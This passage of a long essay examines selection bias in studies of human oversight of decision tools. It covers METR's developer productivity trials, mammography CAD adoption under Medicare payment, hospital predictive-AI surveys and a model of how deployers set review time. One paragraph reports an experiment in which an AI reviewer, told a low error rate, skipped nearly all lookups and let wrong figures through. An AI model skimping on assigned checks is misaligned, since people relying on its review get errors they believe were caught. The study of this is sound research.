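Allcott also compared American hospitals that had hosted clinical trials with those that had not. Of 4,653 hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a drug trial and 1,265 a trial of a surgical or radiation procedure. The trial hospitals were larger and performed more operations. They followed good surgical practice more closely, and fewer of their patients died of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. However, patients rated their doctors and nurses as worse at explaining things, and more patients acquired a new medical condition during their stay, though this may be because these hospitals treat different patients. A hospital that is better at surgery may not be better at checking software, so the comparison does little to show in which direction a hospital study of oversight would be biased.

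In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites a 1998 study by Wennberg and colleagues that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. A regulator who approves a decision tool because reviewers at a few excellent hospitals caught its errors would run the same risk, since reviewers elsewhere might catch fewer.

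Some organisations, unlike the electricity companies, can predict their own results. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) models managers who estimate what a programme would do at their own site and take part only if they expect to benefit. Sites then select themselves on the effect the researcher wants to measure, and repeating the experiment at more willing sites repeats the bias. Ahlin expects this mainly for programmes with a real chance of making things worse.

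An employer that agrees to an oversight study mainly risks having its failures put on record. An insurer whose managers suspect that reviewers approve everything therefore has a reason to refuse, and such refusals would make the published catch rates too high. But managers who suspect a problem may also invite researchers in to find out how bad it is. Researchers can't tell which motive is more common without a record of who refused and why.

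A low rate of agreement does not prove that a result is biased. Ahlin cites a 2016 study by Belot and James of a school nutrition programme in which few sites agreed to an experiment. Belot and James found little evidence that those sites differed from the others or that the estimated effects were wrong. In an American evaluation of job training in the 1980s, researchers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed. Economists suspected bias but could not confirm it or rule it out, because the sites averaged 270 people each, too few to show even whether the effects differed between sites.

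Allcott and Ahlin draw different lessons for research methods. Ahlin shows that a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters can come closer to the truth than an experiment at willing sites. Adopters might have had different results even without the programme, but the bias this adds can partly cancel the bias from measuring effects only at willing sites. In Allcott's data, experiments at other electricity companies predicted a company's results better than a non-experimental estimate from the company itself, so he saw no reason to give up controlled trials.

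### Developers who will not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into a more direct form of selection when it tried to measure how much time AI saves software developers. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI was saving them time, and misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

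The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the trial's design. Developers again had to submit each task before the draw. The draw makes the comparison fair for submitted tasks, but it can't account for the tasks developers withheld.

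Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to join because they would have to do about half of their submitted work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

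The estimates of how AI changed the time per task were as follows, with negative numbers meaning that developers worked faster:

| | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for late 2025 include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up by then and that the estimates are too low. The developers who decline to take part are those who expect the most from AI, and the tasks that participants withhold are those on which they expect AI to save the most time. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on withheld ones. If developers withhold one task in five and all tasks are equally long, the true average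 saving is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, but the trial will measure 5%.

This argument works only if developers know where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about that. If their expectations had nothing to do with the actual savings, withholding tasks would shrink the sample without biasing it. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this in METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% overall. Developers thus seem to have some idea of where AI helps them. But the evidence is weak because TFD deliberately looked for a cut-off that would give a large difference and did not calculate the uncertainty.

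TFD also roughly estimated what the trial would have found with no developers or tasks missing. If half the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable part of the sample, the time saved would have been about 20%. This was meant as a high estimate, and half is probably too much. The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers are affected.

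Selection can also push the estimate up. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work in 5,305 sessions that seven of its own technical staff ran with the coding tool Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. But the sessions included only work the staff had chosen to do with Claude Code, and people choose a tool for the work it does well.

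A survey of 349 technical workers has a similar weakness. The median respondent told METR (2026) that AI made their work three times as fast, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were more willing to respond, the median is too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, reported the smallest gains of any group.

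These figures differ partly because they measure different things. METR (2026) explains that AI changes which tasks people take on. It saves more time on the tasks people do once they have it than on the tasks they did before, and the gain in the value of their work lies between the two. A researcher has to decide which set of tasks an estimate is about before anyone can say whether it is biased.

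METR has since tried a design that gives developers less reason to stay away. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which all participants worked on the same problem, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Each participant had eight hours and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not withhold tasks or be assigned to work without AI. But because everyone had AI, the pilot compares two models and does not show how much time either saves over working without AI.

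### From time saved to errors caught

The developers missing from METR's trial were the keenest users of AI. If the keenest users also stayed away from oversight studies, the effect on the measured catch rate would depend on how well they check. Among Beck and colleagues' volunteers, people who favoured AI let more errors through, so a study without such people would overestimate the catch rate. But someone who uses a tool every day may know its typical mistakes better than a sceptic who avoids it, in which case the study would underestimate the rate.

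Whether keen users decline to take part depends on what a study asks of them. Developers objected to giving up a tool they relied on. Online volunteers who check a researcher's invented figures have nothing to give up, so they have hardly any reason of this kind to decline. Staff in a workplace study could have such a reason, especially if the study follows the usual laboratory procedure of asking for their own answer before showing them the tool's. That procedure takes away much of the time the tool saves, so the staff who most value saving time would have the most reason to decline.

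Code review is the part of software development closest to oversight, since one developer checks another's changes before accepting them. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after AI agents began contributing to their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers whose projects had no AI agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Had the study included only the adopters, the change would have looked like an effect of the agents. Awan did not measure how many faults the developers overlooked, so it is unclear whether the more permissive reviews missed more errors.

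## Which organisations adopt, and why

Organisations usually decide whether to use a decision tool before researchers study how well staff check it. Their reasons for adopting it can affect how well the tool works there and how hard anyone looks for mistakes. A hospital that buys software to find more cancers has reason to ask how many the software still misses, while a hospital that buys it for extra income can earn that income without asking.

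### Who adopts first

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers drew together more than 500 studies of how new practices spread. He sorted people by how soon they adopt something new, from "innovators" to "laggards". In his account, innovators are richer than the rest, have closer contact with scientists, and can absorb the loss if the new thing fails.

*Deterring Drunk Driving*, a study of American states' traffic laws, summarises research linking innovation to an organisation's size, professionalism and spare resources. The evidence on individuals is weaker. *RAMESES publication standards*, a guide to writing research reviews, reprints the conclusions of one large review, which reported a "lack of empirical evidence" for the traits thought to distinguish early adopters. A hospital's budget therefore probably predicts early adoption better than its managers' personalities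 do.

Rogers also distinguished choices that people make for themselves from "authority" decisions, which those in charge make for everyone. Organisations often adopt decision tools by authority decision, as Cigna did and as the Home Office did in its asylum pilots. Adoption then depends largely on what the employer expects to gain and little on the overseer's opinion of the tool.

### Choosing by one's own gain

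Farming offers good evidence on how expected gains drive adoption. Trials at Kenyan research stations found that hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40% to 100%, yet many farmers did not plant hybrid seed. To find out why, Suri (2009) analysed a survey that followed Kenyan farming households from 1996 to 2004 in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*. At least 30% of the households switched to or from hybrid seed between one survey round and the next. Suri's model uses each household's history of planting or not planting hybrid seed to estimate how much it would gain from the seed, even if it never used it.

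Returns to hybrid seed averaged about 60% but ranged from zero or less to about 150%. The farmers with the highest estimated returns did not plant it, because they lived far from the shops that sold seed and fertiliser, and the cost of getting supplies cancelled the gain. A larger group with lower but still high returns planted it every time. A third group gained almost nothing and kept switching between hybrid and other seed. Michler and Tjernström explain in a blog post on the method that low adoption had looked puzzling only because researchers judged the seed by its average return.

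The 150% figure depends on Suri's model, since those farmers never planted the seed during the survey. Still, the pattern suggests that adopters' results may not predict what would happen to everyone else, and that adopters are not always the people for whom a technology works best. Each farmer compares her own gain with her own cost. Economists call it *selection on gains* when the people who adopt are those who expect to benefit most, by their own measure of benefit.

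A farmer who grows more maize can eat it or sell it, so a higher yield usually benefits the person who chose the seed. With a decision tool, the deployer may collect the savings while patients or claimants suffer from the errors. A simple version of the deployer's choice is to adopt when

r + s + λa > k

Here r is the extra revenue from using the tool, s is the value of the staff time it saves (negative if the tool takes more time), a is the value of better decisions to the people they affect, and k is the cost. The weight λ, from 0 to 1, is the share of a that the deployer takes into account.

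Two hypothetical clinics are considering a tool that costs $5 per case and saves no time. Both give patient outcomes a weight of λ = 0.1. At the first clinic, the tool would bring in $8 per case but worsen decisions, harming patients by $20. The clinic values the tool at 8 − 2 = $6, which is more than it costs, and adopts it. At the second, the tool would bring in only $1 per case but improve decisions, benefiting patients by $30. That clinic values it at 1 + 3 = $4 and declines. A researcher who studied only the first clinic would find that the tool harms patients and miss the good it would do at the second.

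Lawsuits, professional pride, competition for patients and payment rules can all raise λ. Under one such rule, a WISeR company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The formula describes adoption, not how carefully people review the output afterwards. But a deployer with a low λ gains little when reviewers catch errors, so it has less reason to pay for their time.

### Mammography software and its early tests

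The fullest historical case is computer-aided detection (CAD) in breast screening. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the marks. CAD can miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue, and the radiologist, as overseer, can correct either error.

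Early tests were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and CAD could have reduced the misses by 77%. That estimate assumes that radiologists act on CAD's correct marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* measured how radiologists performed with and without CAD. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been judged normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without it, but they also called back healthy women in 24% of readings, compared with 17%.

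About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, whereas in ordinary American screening about five in 1,000 are diagnosed within a year. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 16 of the 31 cancers, so there were about 21 marks for each cancer it marked. If it behaved the same way in ordinary screening, a radiologist would see about 1,100 marks for each marked cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed a thousand false marks may treat the next one differently from one who has dismissed twenty. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that most clinical studies of CAD also used sets with extra cancer cases.

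Freer and Ulissey tested CAD on ordinary patients at an American community breast centre in 2001. A radiologist recorded an opinion without the software, then looked at the software's marks and recorded another. The radiologist alone found 41 of 49 cancers, and the marks led to the other eight, an increase of 19.5%. The share of women called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the radiologist rejected 97.4% of the marks.

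This design credits CAD with every cancer found after the marks appear. If radiologists look less carefully the first time because they know the software will check after them, they would have found some of those eight cancers without it. Detecting this effect requires a comparison with radiologists who read without CAD.

### Payment and the spread of CAD

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and in 2000 Congress required Medicare to cover it. According to research by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, reported in Health Imaging's *AIM*, manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as vital to selling the software and lobbied for it. Members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny women progress against breast cancer. Congress had also closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

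By 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 for each use. The share of Medicare screening mammograms read with CAD rose quickly:

| Year | Share read with CAD |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% |
| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2008 | 74% |

The figures up to 2003 come from Fenton's team and cover women aged 68 to 89. The later ones, from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), cover Medicare's fee-for-service patients nationwide. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) cites a Medicare analysis that put the share at only 33% in 2008–2009. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but all these analyses show a steep rise.

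*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the rise to the payment, and the sums make this plausible. In a study of five radiologists that Masud and colleagues describe, CAD added an average of 23 seconds to each reading, or about 64 hours per 10,000 mammograms. Medicare would have paid about $191,000 for that use of CAD at the 2003 rate, or roughly $3,000 per extra hour of work, before the cost of the equipment. At the later Medicare rate of about $7 per use, the payment would have been about $1,100 an hour. Private insurers often paid more than $20 per use.

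CAD also spread because digital mammography, which was being adopted in the same years, made it easier to install. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* concludes that radiologists embraced CAD "in an effort to improve cancer detection". In 2008, private offices used it for 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals for 70%, a gap the paper describes as not a large one. Medicare paid for CAD nationwide, so we cannot compare similar American practices with and without the payment to see how far CAD would have spread on its merits.

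A 2010 survey of 257 American radiologists, summarised by Masud and colleagues, suggests that expected accuracy was not the only reason for adopting CAD. The usual alternative is double reading, in which a second radiologist reads the same image. Of those surveyed, 74% thought double reading improved cancer detection, while 55% thought CAD did. Yet more than three-quarters used CAD for at least some screening mammograms, and 72% did not use double reading. Practices received no extra payment for double reading, which also took more of the radiologists' time. Many of these radiologists may well have believed that CAD helped patients.

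British screening units faced different costs. Double reading is common in Europe, so CAD could replace the second reader there. NEJM Clinician summarises a British trial that randomly assigned the mammograms of 28,204 women to be read by two people, by one person with CAD, or both ways. One reader with CAD found as many cancers as two readers. But *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* estimated that the switch would cost British units of every size money, with an extra £227 per 1,000 women at large units and £590 at small ones, because the equipment and additional follow-up tests would cost more than the reading time saved. British units therefore stood to lose money on CAD despite its good trial result, while American practices could profit from it without knowing whether it found more cancers.

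### CAD in ordinary practice

Fenton and colleagues published a large study of CAD in everyday use in 2007. They linked records from 43 American mammography facilities to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities began using CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the adopters can be compared with the others both before and after they adopted:

| | Never adopted (36) | Adopters, before (7) | Adopters, after (7) |
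|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women with cancer flagged for more tests | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The top row separates selection from the change that followed adoption. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared was 2 percentage points lower than at the other 36. It had been 1 point higher before adoption, so their own rate fell by 3 points. A researcher with data only from after adoption would have missed a third of the fall. The adopters' patients were younger and had less dense breasts, which are easier to read on a mammogram, so the 1-point lead does not mean their radiologists were better.

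The share of cancers flagged at the adopters rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Biopsies increased by a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

The seven early adopters do not seem to have been seeking revenue. Three of them were for-profit, compared with 21 of the other 36. Five gave radiologists feedback on their performance at least twice a year, compared with 14 of the other 36. Seven facilities are too few for firm conclusions, but practices that joined later, when the payment was well established, may have had other priorities. If so, results from the early adopters would not apply to them.

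In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a much larger study, which Pillar covered for HealthManagement.org. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists flagged 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. They correctly cleared about the same share of healthy women either way, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. With CAD they found somewhat more cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the earliest stage. Doctors disagree about how much finding these helps, because many grow slowly.

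Differences between radiologists who used CAD and those who did not could have distorted this comparison. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms with and without CAD, many because they worked at several sites. These radiologists flagged 83.3% of cancers when they used CAD and 89.6% when they did not. If CAD caused the difference, it led to about one more missed cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

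This comparison holds the overseer o fixed. The gap between reading with and without CAD was larger here than in the full sample, so the choice of radiologists does not seem to explain why CAD failed to help. The cases k and the conditions w could still differ. Radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult images, or the sites with CAD may have been busier. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, compared with 337,572 with it, and the confidence interval for the difference almost includes zero. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about the result.

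### Other explanations

Outdated software alone is unlikely to explain why CAD of that period showed no benefit. All seven adopters in the 2007 study used the same product, which the manufacturer later updated, but Lehman and colleagues studied later years and digital images and still found no benefit. We can infer little from their results about the newer AI now used in German breast screening, which is a different technology.

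Radiologists may also have needed time to get used to CAD. Imaging Technology News reports that Ferris Hall made this objection in an editorial published alongside the 2007 study. The seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, and some for as little as two. Fenton and colleagues got similar results when they left out each facility's first three months, and Lehman and colleagues did when they left out each radiologist's first year, so a learning period probably does not explain the findings. Radiologists might even become less accurate after long use if they come to rely on the marks, but neither study tested this.

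In a commentary on the 2015 study that Pillar quotes, Fenton suggested that better digital images might have "swamped" any benefit of CAD. If radiologists can already see most cancers clearly, the software has little to add. That could explain why CAD made no difference overall, but not why the 107 radiologists missed more cancers when they used it.

Over-reliance would explain that result. Taplin and colleagues found in 2006 that radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality as suspicious if CAD had left it unmarked, unless it contained calcium deposits. This is a form of automation bias. The large field studies cannot confirm it because they did not record which cancers CAD had marked. They measure the combined performance of radiologist and software, but not how often radiologists caught cancers that the software missed.

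The field results are also hard to reconcile with the British trial. If one reader with CAD finds as many cancers as two readers, and two readers find more than one reader does, CAD should help a lone reader, but in American practice it apparently did not. The British trial assigned the reading method at random, so its comparison is fairer. But its readers knew they were in a trial, and they worked in a service where double reading was normal. American radiologists used CAD routinely, at facilities that had often been paid to install it. The available data do not show which of these differences matters.

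Estimates that combine several studies lie in between. In an editorial summarised by Health Imaging, Karla Kerlikowske calculated that using CAD for 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers but also lead to 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women.

Practices kept using CAD while its accuracy remained in dispute. In telephone surveys that Masud and colleagues cite, 91.4% of American practices with digital mammography used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. By 2016, the unfavourable 2007 study had been public for nine years, and the larger one from 2015 for about a year. Practices that already owned the equipment could keep collecting the payment at little extra cost, so they had no financial reason to stop.

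### Hospitals today

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a large annual survey for the US health department. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI that works within their electronic patient records, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here includes older statistical models as well as machine learning.

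Hospital adoption fits the research on size and spare resources. Predictive AI was used by 96% of hospitals with at least 400 beds, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. It was used by 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% of independent ones.

The supplier of the record software also made a large difference. Of the hospitals that used the market leader's software, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% got at least some of it from their record supplier. For many hospitals, adopting a tool may therefore mean switching on a feature of a system they already own. A hospital that does this may not have compared the tool's gains with its costs. If so, selection on gains would be weak, and adopters would differ from other hospitals mainly in size and supplier.

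The fastest-growing uses were administrative. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Among all hospitals, the share using it for billing rose from about 24% to 43%. Chang and colleagues compare this to the growing use of generative AI to lighten staff workloads and cut costs.

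About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI still used it to predict inpatients' health, for example to detect infections early, so these figures do not show that hospitals now adopt AI mainly for money. Some of the growth came from hospital systems that introduced a tool at many sites at once, so one decision by a head office can count as dozens of adoptions. Much billing software makes no decision about a patient's care, but scheduling tools are closer to decision tools, because a clinic that expects a patient to miss an appointment may give someone else the same slot.

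### Which hospitals can test

In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own or their system's data, and 74% had tested for bias. Fewer had tested most or all of their models: 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Testing varied widely between types of hospital:

| | Use predictive AI | Users that tested most or all models for accuracy | Users that tested most or all models for bias |
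|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all hospitals that both use predictive AI and have tested most of it for accuracy, which is about 65% for members of a system and 15% for independent hospitals. If published studies come from hospitals that test their tools, few will come from independent hospitals, because fewer of these hospitals use the tools and fewer of the users test them.

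To test CAD, a hospital needs enough cases as well as staff. Fenton and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to show reliably whether CAD changes the share of cancers that radiologists flag. A hospital that reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 25 cancers. If CAD raised the share flagged from 84% to 90%, its radiologists would flag one or two more cancers a year, too few to distinguish from chance. By contrast, a single large practice in North Carolina compared CAD with double reading on its own 231,221 mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News.

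Large hospitals probably differ from small ones in ways that affect oversight. They can afford specialists and data teams, who may notice errors that a general doctor in a rural hospital would miss. But they may also have more cases per reviewer, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Chang and colleagues did not examine which hospitals publish studies. Allcott found that hospitals that host clinical trials are larger than others, so size probably matters here too.

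The survey has its own selection problem. In 2024, 51% of invited hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match all hospitals in size, ownership and similar features, but hospitals that keep good records of their AI may have been more willing to reply. A hospital could also count a test that used data from elsewhere in its system, which might be weak evidence of how the tool performs on that hospital's own patients.

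Whether a hospital tests a model also depends on what it uses the model for. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports an analysis of the 2023 survey, in which hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used them to plan outpatients' follow-up care.

### Motives and the quality of oversight

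The hospital survey covers what hospitals use predictive AI for, who built it, whether anyone has tested it and who is responsible for testing. It does not cover why a hospital adopted a tool, so it cannot show how many did so to save time or money. The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire again covers AI adoption and use.

For-profit hospitals reported the most testing of their models, and 81% of them said they monitored most or all of their models after introducing them, compared with 56% of non-profit hospitals. Ownership is a rough proxy for motive, and by that measure a financial motive does not rule out careful testing. One possible explanation is that a few large companies own many of the for-profit hospitals and test centrally. Another is that a company that depends on a tool for its income wants to know that it works.

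Testing a model does not show how well people oversee it. A hospital can know that its software misses 10% of infections without knowing how many of those its nurses catch. Similarly, the 2010 survey of radiologists recorded what they thought of CAD and whether they used it, but not how many cancers they found. Neither survey can therefore link a deployer's motive to the share of errors its overseers catch.

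The motive may also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes it as highly unlikely that insurers will again pay extra for AI in radiology. Without that payment, r in the formula above would be close to zero, and a practice seeking a financial return would have to get it mainly from s, the staff time the tool saves.

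## How the reason for adopting sets the time for review

A deployer that buys a decision tool to save staff time also has to decide how long an overseer may spend on each case. Shorter reviews save more time but let more errors through. The best review time for the deployer depends on how much an uncaught error would harm it, and that harm also affects whether it wants the tool at all.

### A model of review time

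The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An overseer searches a tool's output for an error. If there is one, a review of t seconds finds it with probability

catch rate = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time it takes to find an error. With τ = 30 seconds, a 30-second review catches 63% of errors, a 60-second review 86% and a 90-second review 95%, so each extra half-minute adds less than the one before. The formula comes from the mathematics of search, developed in the 1940s, and describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the error might be. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses it for a worker who checks an AI's output.

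Let p be the tool's error rate, c the cost of one second of the overseer's time, and L the loss that the deployer bears for each uncaught error. L covers only the deployer's own losses, for example from appeals, lawsuits or lost customers. To keep things simple, the overseer in this model never overrides a correct recommendation. The deployer chooses t to minimise its cost per case:

c·t + L·p·exp(−t/τ)

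The first term is the cost of the review and the second is the expected loss from errors it misses. A longer review pays as long as one more second prevents more loss than it costs. The two are equal when c = (Lp/τ)·exp(−t/τ), which gives the best review time:

t* = τ·ln(Lp/(cτ))

If Lp is smaller than cτ, the deployer does best with no review. With τ = 30 seconds, c = $0.02 per second and p = 5%, a deployer that loses $100 per uncaught error will choose a 64-second review, which catches 88% of errors. One that loses $20 per uncaught error will choose a 15-second review, which catches 40%.

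At the best review time, the residual error is cτ/L, or 0.6% for the first deployer and 3% for the second. The tool's error rate p does not appear in this expression. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derived the same result from a nearly identical model. It means that a better tool shortens the review but leaves just as many errors, until the tool is so good that checking it no longer pays. For the deployer that loses $20 per error, the figures are:

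| Tool's error rate | Review time | Catch rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 seconds | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 15 seconds | 40% | 3% |
| 3% | none | 0% | 3% |
| 1% | none | 0% | 1% |

A falling catch rate therefore does not always mean that decisions are getting worse. The residual error stays exactly constant only with this formula for the catch rate. Lijo found that with other formulas, the error drifts as the tool improves.

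### Who adopts in the model

Suppose that staff without the tool need 90 seconds per case and get 0.5% of cases wrong, and that the tool costs $0.60 per case. A deployer adopts if this lowers its total cost, including its losses from errors. In a second scenario, unaided staff get 2% wrong and the tool costs $1.50. The costs per case are:

| | L = $20 | L = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario, without the tool | $1.90 | $2.30 |
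| First scenario, with the tool | $1.51 | $2.47 |
| Second scenario, without the tool | $2.20 | $3.80 |
| Second scenario, with the tool | $2.41 | $3.37 |

In the first scenario only the deployer with L = $20 adopts. It gains by cutting the time per case from 90 seconds to 15, and its error rate rises from 0.5% to 3%. A laboratory study that gave people 60 seconds with the same tool would predict a residual error of 0.7%.

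Both selection and changed conditions contribute to this gap. If a regulator gave the tool to both deployers and let each choose its review time, their average residual error would be 1.8%. Letting deployers set the time therefore raises the error from 0.7% to 1.8%, and letting them choose whether to adopt raises it to 3%. If a law instead fixed the review at 60 seconds, the error with the tool would be 0.7% whichever deployer adopted it. But the deployer with L = $20 would then pay $1.94 per case with the tool and $1.90 without it, so it would not adopt.

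In the second scenario, only the deployer with L = $100 adopts. Its staff make many mistakes without the tool, so it buys the tool mainly to reduce errors, and it gives overseers 64 seconds for review. Its residual error is 0.6%, slightly below the laboratory's prediction.

In the first scenario, deployers adopt the tool if L, their loss per error, is below about $49 or above about $239. Deployers above $239 review each case for at least 90 seconds. They save no time and use the tool to get fewer errors than their staff would make alone. An average catch rate across all adopters would describe neither group.

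A payment for using the tool, such as Medicare's payment for mammography software, can instead change who adopts without shortening anyone's review. If someone paid 20 cents per case in the first scenario, the deployer with L = $100 would adopt too. It would still review each case for 64 seconds, because the tool's price is not in the formula for t*.

Lijo proposes judging such trade-offs by dividing what the tool saves by the number of extra errors, which doesn't require first deciding how bad an error is. In the first scenario, the adopter saves about $0.89 per case in staff and tool costs but makes 2.5 more errors per 100 cases. The tool is therefore worthwhile overall only if an error costs everyone affected less than about $36 in total. The adopter counts only $20 of the cost of each error, so it adopts the tool even if the full cost is $1,000.

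### Other reasons for a short review

A deployer that cares about errors may still choose a short review if it underestimates how often the tool errs. Suppose the deployer with L = $100 believes that the tool errs in 1% of cases, when the true rate is 5%. It will plan for 15 seconds of review and end up with a residual error of 3%, like the deployer with L = $20. Better information about the tool would lead the first deployer to review for longer but would not change the second one's choice.

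Lijo tested the effect of such a belief on AI reviewers. An AI model checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI, and could look up any of the nine figures in each brief. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When the reviewer knew this rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the 40. In a separate test with several stated error rates, the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the formula implies a gradual change. The reviewer's instructions specified the cost of a lookup and of an error, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

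A backlog, which volunteers in an online study don't have, can also shorten reviews. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one case delays the others, so a busy team checks fewer drafts. In the illustration, this delay amounts to a higher c. If a backlog doubles c to $0.04, the deployer with L = $100 cuts its review from 64 seconds to 43, and its residual error doubles to 1.2%. The deployer with L = $20 stops reviewing altogether.

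Overseers may spend less time on review than the deployer allows. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, described weighing the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI when deciding how much to check. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. This fits the idea that people ration their checking, though participants also described paying less attention without noticing at the time.

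### Whether less time means fewer errors caught

The model assumes that overseers catch more errors when they have more time. Patent examination offers evidence from a workplace, though without AI. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Frakes and Wasserman found in 2014 that halving the time for an application raised the share that American examiners granted by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The examiners and the written standard were the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites related evidence that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that reduced their hours per application, and that these patents were less likely to be valid.

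A patent examiner has to find a reason to refuse an application, so lack of time favours granting the patent. But a doctor who can sign denials in batches, as former Cigna employees described, needs more time to approve a claim than to deny it. Time pressure may therefore push overseers towards whichever decision takes less work.

Experiments with AI give less consistent results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit. The AI was a working system that made real mistakes, and it was highly accurate on only about half the images.

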